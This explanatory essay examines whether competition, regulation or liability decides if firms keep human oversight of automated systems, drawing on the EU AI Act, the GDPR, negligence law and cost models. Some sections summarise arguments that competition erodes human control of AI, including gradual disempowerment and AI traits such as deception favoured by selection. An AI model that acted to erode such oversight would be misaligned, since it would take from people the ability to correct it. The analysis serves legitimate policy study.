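# Whether Cost Pressure or Regulation Decides if Humans Keep Overseeing Automated Systems

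## What counts as human oversight

Human oversight of an automated system is any arrangement in which a person can notice, correct or stop what the system does. Industries differ widely in how much oversight they keep. Facebook removed about 23.8 million posts and other items in the European Union in the first half of 2025, 19.3 million of them (81%) automatically, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). An airliner, by contrast, must carry two pilots, although the autopilot flies most of the cruise.

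There are three possible explanations for why people keep or stop overseeing automated systems. Competition on cost may remove the human, because a firm that drops human checks can undercut one that pays for them. Law may keep the human where a rule requires one. Customers and liability may keep the human even without such a rule, because clients want a person who answers for the work and because a bad enough mistake costs more than the checking would have.

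Facebook and the airliner both have human oversight, but of different kinds and at very different costs. Facebook still employs reviewers, and the airliner's pilots supervise without approving each movement of the controls.

### From approving everything to answering complaints

The most expensive kind of oversight is per-decision review, often called "human in the loop", in which a person approves each output before it takes effect. In *AI and Human Oversight*, Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) give the example of software that picks participants for a clinical trial, with a researcher who checks its selections against the patients' health, medical history and other medication. The organisation has to pay for the researcher's time and wait for the review. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that the wait can be the bigger problem in a medical emergency.

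Under supervisory monitoring ("human on the loop"), the system runs without waiting for approval while a person watches and can step in, as pilots do while cruising. One person can cover far more output this way, but someone has to be on duty whenever the system is running. Kandikatla and Radeljić recommend monitoring for low-risk systems and per-decision review for riskier ones, but the choice seems to depend on speed as well as risk. A passenger jet's autopilot is among the highest-stakes automated systems, yet pilots monitor it because nobody could approve its control movements one by one in time.

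In full retrospective review, a person checks every decision after it has taken effect. This takes as long as checking beforehand, but it doesn't delay the decisions, and staff can do it the next morning. By the time they find a wrong decision, however, it has already affected someone. Sampling applies the same review to a fraction of the decisions. It is good at exposing mistakes that a system makes repeatedly, but it doesn't help people whose cases aren't selected.

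The lowest level of oversight is human appeal on request, where nobody looks at a decision unless the person it affects complains. An appeal only counts as human oversight if a person hears it. Appeals can add up to a lot of checking. The European Commission reports that users have appealed 165 million content moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems since the EU's Digital Services Act gave them the right to, and that the platforms reversed 30% of them, or about 50 million. The 30% is not an error rate for moderation in general, since people mostly appeal the decisions they think are wrong.

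Suppose, for illustration, that a system makes a million decisions a month and a person takes three minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 50,000 hours, whether before or after they take effect. Checking a 1% sample takes 500 hours. If one decision in a thousand is appealed, checking the appeals takes 50 hours. This ranking is rough, because one supervisor who watches many machines can cost less than an office that rereads everything, and a large number of appeals can cost more than a small sample.

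A bank might start by having a loan officer decide every loan application. After a year, software makes the decisions while the officer watches a dashboard. Later, an auditor reads the previous month's decisions, then only one in a hundred of them, and eventually people are involved only when rejected applicants phone the bank. The bank never removes people entirely, so it can truthfully say at every stage that they remain involved, even as their involvement shrinks.

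An organisation can also occupy several places on this list at once. In the same six months of 2025, by Meta's count, 99% of Facebook's spam removals in the EU were automatic, compared with 15% of its removals for bullying and harassment. Notices of allegedly illegal content that users filed under the Digital Services Act all went to manual review, except duplicates, which received the same decision as the first notice. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* says people also write the policies, train the software and monitor its performance. Human oversight is therefore better described as a matter of degree, varying by type of decision, than as kept or removed.

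*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites earlier studies that found contradictions in how Facebook, Instagram and X described their own moderation. Their transparency reports disclosed heavy use of solely automated moderation, but their entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions described actions that were not fully automated. The percentages above are therefore best read as one company's own account. They also cover only removals, not the posts that software examined and left up.

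### Nominal and effective oversight

Whether a person overseeing a system makes a difference depends on more than their place in the process. Oversight is nominal when someone is formally responsible but lacks the time, information or authority to change the outcome. It is effective when the person detects a useful share of the system's errors and can correct them. "Useful" is unavoidably vague because the share needed depends on the task. Catching a third of the errors might be enough for spam filtering but far too little for chemotherapy dosing.

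The time a reviewer has for each case is easy to check. Someone who must clear 1,000 cases in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, so a job description that requires careful judgment makes little difference. The reviewer's information and authority are harder to check from outside. A caseworker may get a risk score without the reasons for it, or may need a supervisor's signature to depart from the score but not to follow it.

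The share of a system's errors that human oversight corrects is roughly the product of three shares: the share of errors that reach a person, the share of those that the person notices, and the share of the noticed errors that the person can reverse. A reviewer who sees every decision, notices 10% of the errors and can reverse half of those corrects 5% of all errors. An appeals desk that hears about only 20% of the errors, recognises 80% of those and can reverse all the ones it recognises corrects 16%. These figures are made up, but they illustrate how the cheapest form of oversight on the list can correct more errors than the most expensive one if reviewers in the expensive one notice few errors or can reverse few of those they notice.

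Overseers can notice so few errors partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. Ben Green argued in 2022, in a passage that Kandikatla and Radeljić quote, that people are unable to perform the oversight that policies ask of them, and that such policies lend legitimacy to faulty government algorithms. He would move the main burden from individual overseers to institutions. Nominal overseers who can't catch errors can still be made to take the blame for them. Kandikatla and Radeljić pass on a warning about this "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians and even patients are blamed for failures that began in opaque software.

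### What Article 14 and Article 22 require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. These are AI systems that are certain regulated products or safety components of them, and systems for listed uses in areas such as education, hiring, credit scoring and the courts. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

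The provider of such a system, meaning the company that develops it, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In the current text, European Commission's *Article 14*, the person who does the overseeing must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

1. Understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies.
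2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Interpreting a system's output is difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which ten men and ten women apply for a job and the software invites four of the men and three of the women. The provider has declared that no group's selection rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, but the threshold doesn't establish whether the gap is due to discrimination or the small sample. The overseer has to apply EU non-discrimination law, which relies more on context than on ratios.

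In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, reads Article 14 of the EU AI Act as requiring a human who can override the system, not merely one who is present. He points to draft Commission guidelines under which a company cannot take its system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who is unable to overturn the output.

This requirement is hard to enforce. A regulator can see that a company assigned and trained an overseer, but Bauer says this is a poor proxy for the ability to catch a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier insist that effectiveness is the legal standard, but they expect breaches to be hard to prove because a single bad decision rarely demonstrates automation bias. Experts would have to examine working conditions, for instance by using time stamps to check how long overseers spent on reviews. The Act also splits responsibility awkwardly.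 The provider must make overseers aware of the bias, while the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) controls the workload and working environment that help to cause it. Article 26 does require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention the bias.

Article 14 requires per-decision review only for remote biometric identification. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though this requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. For everything else, supervisory monitoring seems sufficient. Reviewing a monthly sample is probably not enough on its own, since it gives nobody the power to override the system "in any particular situation".

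Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. Safeguards must apply under each exception, and in the contract and consent cases the person can ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. An organisation with a valid exception can therefore legally move directly from having a human in every decision to offering a human appeal only on request.

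Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which raises the question of whether a decision is still automated if a clerk clicks "approve" under every score. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a version of this question in 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that a decision is automated if it rested decisively on an automated one, even if the person responsible had both formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. They argue that a company can therefore comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. Britain's version of the GDPR explicitly uses the test of "meaningful human involvement". Anyone who applies it must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A* sets out.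 Both tests are demanding on paper, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it is almost impossible to prove from outside that a human really made a given decision.

### Four things "regulation" can mean

People who claim that regulation keeps humans in place may have quite different rules in mind.

The simplest oversight rules explicitly require people. For example, two pilots must be on the flight deck, and two people must verify a biometric match. An operator that wants to remove a required person must first get the rule changed or get an exemption, however good its software is.

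Other rules require a level of safety without specifying how to achieve it. Aviation's "equivalent level of safety" test, for example, requires a new arrangement to be shown to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Such a rule keeps a human in the role only as long as nobody can prove that the system is as safe without one. Article 14 combines the two types of rule by requiring that natural persons oversee the system and that they be able to do so effectively.

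Licensing reserves certain acts for members of a profession. For example, a doctor must sign the prescription and a lawyer must represent the client. This guarantees that a named professional is responsible, but it does much less to guarantee that they have checked anything, because software can do nearly all the work before they sign.

Finally, liability law doesn't require a human overseer but makes the organisation pay for harm after it happens. The European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive from its work programme in February 2025. According to Bauer, what remains is a revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026. It obliges defendants to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Although liability is law,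 it belongs with customers in the third explanation rather than with the rules in the second, because liability and demanding customers both leave the firm to work out whether a human check is worth the money.

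## What a firm weighs before paying for a human check

To decide whether a human check is worth the money, a firm compares what the check saves or earns with what it costs. The model below is a simplified illustration of that comparison rather than a result from the literature, and its examples use invented numbers. For each decision the software makes, the firm gains from keeping the reviewer if

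p·d·s·L + w + q·F > c

where:

- p is the share of decisions that the software gets wrong
- d is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects
- L is the harm that an error does, whoever suffers it
- s is the share of that harm that the firm bears (its internalised loss)
- w is what customers pay extra for the check
- q·F is the expected penalty for omitting the check: the chance q that an authority penalises the firm, times the penalty F
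- c is what the check costs, including any delay.

The first term is the money the firm saves when the reviewer prevents harm it would have paid for. Reviewers also overturn a share f of the correct decisions. If each of these mistakes costs the firm K, the firm has to add (1 − p)·f·K to c.

### Two worked examples

Suppose software decides whether social media posts stay up, and it gets 5% of these decisions wrong. A human reviewer would catch 60% of the errors, and each error does $5 of harm, mostly to users and the people they write about. The platform bears only 2% of that harm, so the reviewer saves it $0.003 per post and costs it $0.10. The platform drops the check if no customer pays extra for it and no rule requires it.

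If the platform bore all the harm, the same check would be worth $0.15 and the platform would keep it. The check would pay for itself only if the platform bore at least two-thirds of the harm. If reviewers also overturned 3% of the right decisions, at a cost of $2 each, the check would cost almost $0.06 more, and even a platform that bore all the harm would do better without the check.

A pilot program in Utah lets software renew prescriptions. Suppose the software gets 1% of renewals wrong, a doctor would catch 70% of the errors, and the average error does $20,000 of harm, half of which the firm pays for. The doctor's check is then worth $70 per renewal to the firm and costs $10, so the firm keeps it.

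If better software cuts the error rate to 0.1%, the check is worth only $7 to the firm, which drops it. The break-even point is about one error in 700 renewals. An expected penalty of $5, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $5,000 fine, would raise the check's value to the firm to $12, and the firm would keep the doctor. At the 0.1% error rate, the doctor prevents an average of $14 of total harm per renewal, including the firm's losses, so without the penalty the firm would drop a check that prevents more harm than it costs.

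### Which reasons survive better software

The three explanations for keeping or removing humans depend on different terms in the inequality. The competition explanation depends mainly on c, since a rival without the doctor can charge $10 less per renewal. The legal explanation depends on q·F, which can be so large that the other terms hardly matter, for instance when an operator would lose its licence, or close to zero if nobody enforces the rule. The customer and liability explanation depends on w and s.

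The error rate p appears only in the first term on the left. Cutting it to a tenth also cuts the value of the doctor's check as liability protection to a tenth, but doesn't directly change the expected penalty or what customers pay for a person's involvement. Greater accuracy can still reduce both indirectly. Customers who pay for a doctor because they fear software errors may stop once errors become rare, though those who simply want to deal with a doctor may keep paying. Under an "equivalent level of safety" rule, the expected penalty disappears once the software passes the test.

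More accurate software may also make reviewers worse at their job. Bauer argues that the human capability to oversee a system decays precisely when the system is good. If the doctor's catch rate fell from 70% to 35% as errors became rare, her check would be worth $3.50 instead of $7. (How many errors reviewers actually catch is an empirical question with very different answers in different jobs.)

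Better software wouldn't make her mistakes rarer. Suppose she wrongly refuses 1% of sound renewals. If the software made errors in 0.1% of 10,000 renewals, she would stop seven bad ones and about 100 good ones. At $300 for each wrong refusal, this adds $3 to the cost of each check, and the $5 penalty is no longer enough for the firm to keep her.

However, a firm that trusts its software to renew prescriptions may next let it write first prescriptions, where an error could do much more harm. Human checks can therefore remain worthwhile for new tasks even after the firm drops them from old ones.

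### The missing barge attendant

A well-known test in American negligence law for whether someone should have paid for a precaution comes from a case about an absent human overseer. In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had adjusted its lines. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody noticed the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours before it broke loose.

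In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who fails to take those precautions is negligent if B is less than P times L. Hand did not assign numbers to these. He considered the crowded wartime harbour, the short January days and the attendant's need to go ashore at times ("the barge must not be the bargee's prison"). He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, and left open whether custom could excuse an absence at night.

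The owner therefore had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. It bore none of the damage from the collision, because Hand saw no reason to think the tug's men would have listened if the attendant had objected to how they tied up the barge. In the model's terms, d was close to zero for the collision but high for the sinking, where the attendant could have called for the pumps.

Hand's test resembles the model, except that it includes the harm to everyone, while the firm counts only its own share. A firm that dropped the doctor at an error rate of 0.1% would fail the test, because it would save $10 by allowing $14 of preventable harm. If injured patients could reliably collect damages, the firm would pay for all the harm and so keep the doctor, even without a rule that mentions doctors. In practice, some patients never learn what went wrong, and others can't prove it or can't afford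 to sue.

Negligence law can also make a reviewer worth more to a firm than the errors she catches. A firm that has taken reasonable care is generally not liable in negligence for the errors it misses. This gives it a reason to employ a good reviewer, or a nominal one if courts mistake her presence for care.

Courts will struggle to quantify the test when the precaution is a person checking AI. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, by the lawyer Nanda Min Htin, gives the example of a hospital whose software detects tumours from patterns that clinicians can't see. The burden of verifying its output "effectively approaches infinity", so by the arithmetic alone the hospital would never be negligent for skipping the check. Htin also expects courts to reason from hindsight, since even developers often can't explain why a system failed.

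Htin proposes replacing the vague burden of watching carefully with the cost of specific steps. The organisation using the system would have to design the reviewer's job around human limits, for example by making judges write down their reasoning before they see a risk score. The developer would have to show that it followed a recognised risk-management standard. This would make B easier to measure, although a firm could follow every step and still have reviewers who catch few errors.

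Htin wants firms to report serious failures and near misses to a central database so that P can be estimated. Insurers could also help, because they see claims from many firms and can charge more to those that take fewer precautions. For lower premiums to justify a safety measure, it has to cost less than the reduction in the premium, although Htin suggests that a firm will adopt it if it costs less than the premium itself. An insurer can't set that reduction sensibly without some idea of how many errors the reviewer catches.

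### When checking costs more than the work

Suppose a doctor used to handle a whole renewal for $25, and software now does it for $0.50, plus $10 for a doctor to check it. The check makes up 95% of the new cost, even though the doctor's hourly rate hasn't changed, so a manager looking for savings will consider cutting the check first.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy around this imbalance. In its core model, the cost of automating a task is the task's difficulty divided by the available computing power. The cost of verifying the result is the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the true outcome to become known, divided by the expert's experience. That time ranges from milliseconds for a compiler error to years for a venture capital investment, and it counts as a cost because the verifier is responsible for the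 outcome until then. Firms automate a task when the machine costs less than the worker's wage. They can afford to verify the result only if the cost is within a "verification budget", the most they are willing to pay for safety. This budget corresponds to the left-hand side of the inequality above.

As computing power grows without limit, automation becomes cheaper than human labour for every task. The range of tasks that people can affordably verify doesn't grow with computing power, because verification depends on human experience. A growing set of tasks is therefore cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate these tasks anyway when someone else bears most of the harm.

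In the model, automation can also erode experience, because people gain it by doing the work that software takes over. In the long run, an expert's experience is proportional to the time they spend on real work and simulated practice. Halving that time would eventually halve their experience and, at the same wage, double the cost of verification. Hiring the very best experts may not help, because their pay can rise faster than the time they save.

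Catalini and colleagues also derive how much a firm would choose to spend on verification. This amount rises with the firm's liability and the amount of AI it deploys, and falls as the AI becomes better aligned with what people want. The last result matches the falling value of the doctor's check as software improves. They expect firms to hire expert verifiers where failure is expensive, as in healthcare, finance and defence, and to do without them where the harm is spread thinly or enforcement is weak.

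A firm might try to avoid the cost of a human check by having a second AI check the first. Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots, so the firm would record more verified output while missing the errors that matter. In the simple model, c would fall almost to zero, but d would also fall without anyone noticing.

The theory explains why oversight could become scarce, but it is not evidence that this is happening. Its main results follow from the assumed shapes of the two cost curves. Catalini and colleagues only sketch the extensions on liability and expert hiring, and leave the full treatment for a later version. The most doubtful assumption is that checking will continue to depend so heavily on human time. They acknowledge that better monitoring tools and simulated training could make checking cheaper, and that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier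 to check than to produce.

### How large a promise courts will enforce

Customers have little reason to pay extra for a human check unless they believe it works, and they usually can't see whether it does. A firm could persuade them by promising to pay a large sum if its work fails. The promise would be too expensive for a firm whose reviewers catch nothing, so it would signal real oversight. In a formal model from September 2026, Bauer examines how large such a penalty can be before courts refuse to enforce it. The firm would owe this penalty to its client, not to a regulator as a fine, so it affects w and s more than q·F.

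Bauer assumes that a firm's promise to compensate a client for failures works only if the payments also cover failures the client can't prove. If clients can prove 85% of failures, the firm must promise at least 1.18 times the value of the job. The promise must be larger when the reviewer relies on the same underlying AI model as the software under review, because the two then tend to make the same errors, which makes failures harder to prove. At the midpoint of Bauer's range, the provable share falls to 51% and the required promise rises to 1.96 times the job's value, or about $196,000 instead of $118,000 for a $100,000 job. The firm also needs enough capital or insurance to pay.

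English courts refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. Bauer assumes they would count preserving human oversight as such an interest, but only if promises to preserve it could distinguish firms with real oversight from firms without it. That depends on how much the market expects courts to enforce.

This circularity can produce two stable outcomes. In the first, everyone expects courts to enforce large promises, the promises are informative, and courts enforce them. In the second, courts enforce only compensation for the actual loss, which is never enough to make a promise informative because clients can't prove every failure. With the numbers Bauer chose for England, the first outcome allows promises of four times the loss, and the tipping point between the two outcomes is 1.77 times the loss. With other plausible inputs,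 it falls between about 1.6 and 2.2 times. For the United States and Austria, only the second outcome exists.

A temporary loss of insurance could then lower expectations permanently. Bauer considers the exclusions for generative AI that insurers introduced in January 2026. In the model, if these exclusions reduce a firm's ability to pay to 1.5 times the value of a job for three periods, expectations fall below the tipping point and don't recover when the insurance returns, though they do if it returns after one period.

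All of this depends on a legal premise that no court has tested. Bauer knows of no judgment that treats maintaining professional capability behind AI-assisted work as a legitimate interest. Bauer also describes the numbers as calibrated, not estimated, and the fourfold figure for England comes from a single dispute over a default interest rate. Firms might avoid the problem by writing the promise as a price adjustment, which English penalty law doesn't cover, and the damage would then be at most the cost of redrafting the contract. Bauer also assumes that clients won't pay for oversight that no contract certifies, although a good reputation or an independent audit might persuade some of them. The model still shows a real difficulty for the customer explanation, because a firm with excellent reviewers may be unable to charge for them.

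### What the inequality leaves out

A firm can choose to review only the riskiest cases, an option the simple model leaves out. Suppose the software can flag the 10% of renewals that contain 80% of the errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, having a doctor review 1,000 renewals costs $10,000 and prevents $7,000 in losses. Reviewing only the 100 flagged renewals costs $1,000 and prevents $5,600 in losses. The firm may therefore have a good reason to keep the doctor part-time even when checking every renewal costs more than it saves.

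The model also assumes the firm knows its error rate. If it audits 1,000 renewals and finds one error, its best estimate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%. The doctor's check could therefore be worth anything from $0.18 to $39, assuming the auditors missed nothing. Reviewers help narrow this range because they record errors as they work, and their corrections can help developers improve the software. A firm that removes them loses this information as well as the protection, and may not notice if the software later gets worse.

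Rare disasters are even harder to include. Suppose each renewal carries a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $50 million disaster, perhaps because a faulty update gives thousands of patients the wrong dose. This adds $50 to the expected harm per renewal, yet a firm that has processed 100,000 renewals has about a 90% chance of never having seen such a disaster. Even a firm that knew the odds might ignore most of the risk, because it can't lose more than it owns. If it has $2 million, a doctor who would prevent 70% of these disasters saves the public $35 per renewal but saves the firm at most $1.40. With the $7 she saves it on ordinary errors, the firm gains at most $8.40 per renewal, less than the $10 she costs.

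## The view that competition removes human oversight

On the competition view, a firm can't keep the doctor for long at a loss of $1.60 on every renewal. A rival without a doctor will charge less and take its customers until the firm drops the check or closes.

### Firms that keep control fall behind

The best-known version of this argument is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Economies serve human interests partly because people steer them on purpose, for example through boycotts and strikes, and partly because they can't run without human labour. AI could weaken both people's ability to steer the economy and its need for their labour. The loss of oversight inside firms is an early step in this process.

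In this view, humans start to lose oversight when AI makes better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A firm that insists on strict human oversight gets less of the benefit, and Kulveit and colleagues think it could become unable to compete. The gap widens as firms grow, because a firm can copy software for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Investors therefore prefer firms that don't depend on people.

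Rules for AI also lag behind those for human labour. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social security contributions and meet safety standards, while AI labour carries few equivalent costs. The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, so Kulveit and colleagues exaggerated when they wrote in January 2025 that AI operated in a "regulatory vacuum".

Firms and workers who expect software to take over a task stop investing in the skills for that task, which leaves fewer people able to check the software. Catalini and colleagues add that senior experts speed up this loss of skill when they turn their knowledge into training data for the software that replaces them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for people to follow, so hiring more overseers may not help.

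The competitive disadvantage in this argument is an expectation, not a measurement. How large it is will depend on the industry.

### Oversight can decline without anyone deciding to drop it

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI: individuals must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks focuses mainly on traits of AI agents, such as deception, but the same reasoning applies to firms' habits of checking automated systems.

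Suppose two firms each make half of an industry's decisions. One has people check every decision and doesn't grow, while the other has people check none and grows by 20% a year. After ten years, people check only about 14% of the industry's decisions, although neither firm has changed its policy.

Hendrycks describes a scenario, which he labels speculative, in which overseers check AI outputs carefully at first. After months or years in which nothing needs correcting, companies remove the checks for efficiency.

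Competition can remove checks that would have saved firms more than they cost. Suppose dropping a check lets a firm cut its prices but brings a 5% chance each year of a loss that bankrupts it. About 77% of the firms that dropped the check will still be trading after five years, and by then they may have driven the careful firms out of business.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) gives three historical examples of competition undermining safety. Ford, under pressure from imports, planned to design and manufacture the Pinto in 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing was rushing to compete with Airbus when it introduced a new flight-control system with inadequate testing and pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. In Bhopal, India, a Union Carbide subsidiary neglected maintenance and training as profits fell,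 before a gas leak killed thousands in 1984.

These cases support the general claim that commercial pressure makes firms less careful. However, none involves a firm removing a person who checked automated decisions, and a list of disasters can't show how often competition has this effect.

### Why software that acts may beat software that advises

One proposal for making AI safe is to build only "tool AIs", which give advice and leave people to approve and carry out every action. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that tool AIs would lose out to "agent AIs", which act on their own.

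His economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up only one of its steps. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading algorithm takes to reach a decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of the process. The speed gained by removing the person therefore grows as the software improves. If software prepares a decision in nine minutes and a person approves it in one, removing the person makes the process 11% faster. If better software prepares the decision in six seconds, removing the person makes the process 11 times as fast.

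Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because agents can choose which data to collect and which experiments to run. He argues that an agent should never do worse than a tool if it has enough data to learn when to stop, because it can always refrain from acting. That condition is demanding where mistakes are rare and disastrous.

His best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from moves the programs suggested. By around 2007, teams increasingly won by exploiting mistakes made by their opponents' human partners, including misclicks. People now mainly help to prepare openings. But a chess game quickly produces a result that nobody disputes, so players could tell when the human had become a liability, whereas an employer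 may never learn whether the applicants its software rejected would have been better than the people it hired.

The argument from speed also applies mainly to delay. A firm with many cases can hire more reviewers to work in parallel, which costs money but doesn't make each customer wait longer. Delay does serious harm in high-frequency trading but probably matters much less for a mortgage. Even a trading firm can limit in advance how much its software may buy, instead of having someone approve each trade.

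### The legal version

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Fagan (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the duties of company directors. He imagines a company whose tax software scans the tax code and updates its own advice. The directors have a duty to monitor the company's compliance with the law, so they might need human specialists to double-check the updates.

Fagan thinks that once the software is better than the specialists, directors could fulfil their duties without human verification. They would only have to ensure that the software stayed better, perhaps just by confirming that it was up to date. Nobody expects an accountant to redo a pocket calculator's sums by hand. In his view, human oversight remains essential only while people are at least competitive with machines at the task or at monitoring it.

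If Fagan is right, a legal duty can stop requiring human oversight even if its wording doesn't change. Rules that explicitly require people are more durable. Delaware, for example, requires company directors to be natural persons, but a company there could still end up with human directors who have little left to oversee.

Fagan's test compares the person with the machine, but a firm also needs to know how well the two do together. A reviewer who makes more errors than the software can still improve the result if the two make different mistakes. Suppose a specialist working alone gets 5% of returns wrong and the software gets 1% wrong. If the specialist catches 30% of the software's errors and almost never overrules a correct answer, together they get about 0.7% wrong. Calculators are an exception because they make almost no errors.

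### Whether competition also wears down the rules

People who hold the competition view often claim both that competition removes human oversight where no rule requires it and that it weakens the rules that do require it. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

When a rule binds every competitor, a firm that obeys it doesn't fall behind. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* relies on this reasoning when it recommends safety regulation as a common standard and urges people to stay involved in key decisions. Competition might create support for such a rule, since a firm that wants to keep its doctor gains from a law that makes its rivals employ one too. A voluntary agreement would be less reliable. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), an economic model of job losses, automating is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, so each firm would gain by breaking an agreement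 to limit automation.

Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence, including mandatory human oversight, to weaken and serve mostly as "stopgaps". Companies can lobby against the rules, as the tobacco industry did for decades. They can also evade them, and the more profit a rule costs them, the stronger their incentive to hand decisions to AI regardless of the rule's letter or spirit. Countries also compete with each other, so one that insists on expensive oversight may fall behind others economically.

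Fagan describes an extreme form of evasion, in which an automated tax-filing service hides who owns it, pays no tax and undercuts services with known owners. A regulator would find it as hard to make such a business employ a human reviewer as to tax it. Fagan proposes giving ownership to whoever first takes control of the software, and adding a bounty if the software alone isn't worth claiming.

Governments can also exempt a product from a rule, as Utah has done with its pilot program for prescription renewals. But a weaker rule doesn't prove that competition weakened it. The EU's postponement of its requirements for high-risk AI could reflect industry pressure or simply a lack of finished technical standards.

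*How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability for AI agents, replies that people will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI, so the remedy for most kinds of disempowerment is political. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes may count for less once automated firms have the money to shape policy and public opinion, and once governments depend on taxing AI profits instead of wages.

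Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues contains only feedback that worsens the loss of control. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise against it and come into conflict over it, with outcomes that vary by political regime. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but doubt this would be enough. Jedlička's historical analogies mainly illustrate recurring patterns, so they make resistance plausible without showing that it would succeed.

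The claim about rules still seems the weaker of the two, because a manager can drop an optional check in an afternoon, while repealing a law usually takes a political majority.

### What the argument needs

Competition normally forces out a human check only if the check costs the firm more than it saves, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this is typical. Firms can also respond to an expensive check by automating less instead of dropping the check. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely adopted AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code, whose output people could check in seconds. They expect much unchecked automation, but they also think verification could become a company's most defensible advantage.

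The argument also assumes that the firm has rivals who can undercut it. A monopolist would save money by cutting human checks too, but it can afford to keep them. *The AI Layoff Trap* finds that the incentive to over-automate is strongest in fragmented industries, because firms ignore the demand that their layoffs collectively destroy. Something similar could happen with oversight. If a firm with 2% of the market made an unchecked error that damaged trust in the whole industry, it might bear only about 2% of the loss. This extension is speculative, since the model covers jobs and assumes a single sector of identical firms.

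Finally, buyers must be unable to see the human check or unwilling to pay for it. Fagan suggests that sellers can get around customers' preference for a person by splitting the service. Customers who want a person in case of a tax audit may let software prepare the return if a human handles any audit, in which case their preference protects only the audit work.

Oversight can also weaken without competition. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh, Passi et al., 2026) argues that extended use of AI erodes the mental skills that overseers need. This could happen at a monopoly or a government agency, so a decline in reviewers' effectiveness doesn't show that competition caused it.

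### What the view predicts

The competition view predicts that as software improves, firms in lightly regulated sectors will shift from reviewing each decision towards monitoring, sampling and appeals. The shift would be fastest where firms have many rivals, delay is expensive and other people bear the harm. Firms that kept more human checks would lose customers or reduce their checks too.

If this view is right, people in heavily regulated sectors would stay for as long as the rules require them, but firms would spend as little on them as the law allows. Reviewers would get less time for each case, and oversight would become nominal. If competition also weakens regulation, governments would gradually loosen the requirements, especially where the savings are large or companies can easily move abroad.

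Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected supervisory monitoring to replace it. In a defence surveillance project, national law blocked that change, whatever the technology could do, by requiring human responsibility for lethal decisions. These findings fit the predictions for both kinds of sector, but they are mostly evidence of what people expect. An interviewee from the energy industry also gave growing confidence in the system, rather than pressure from rivals, as the reason to "incrementally release the human".

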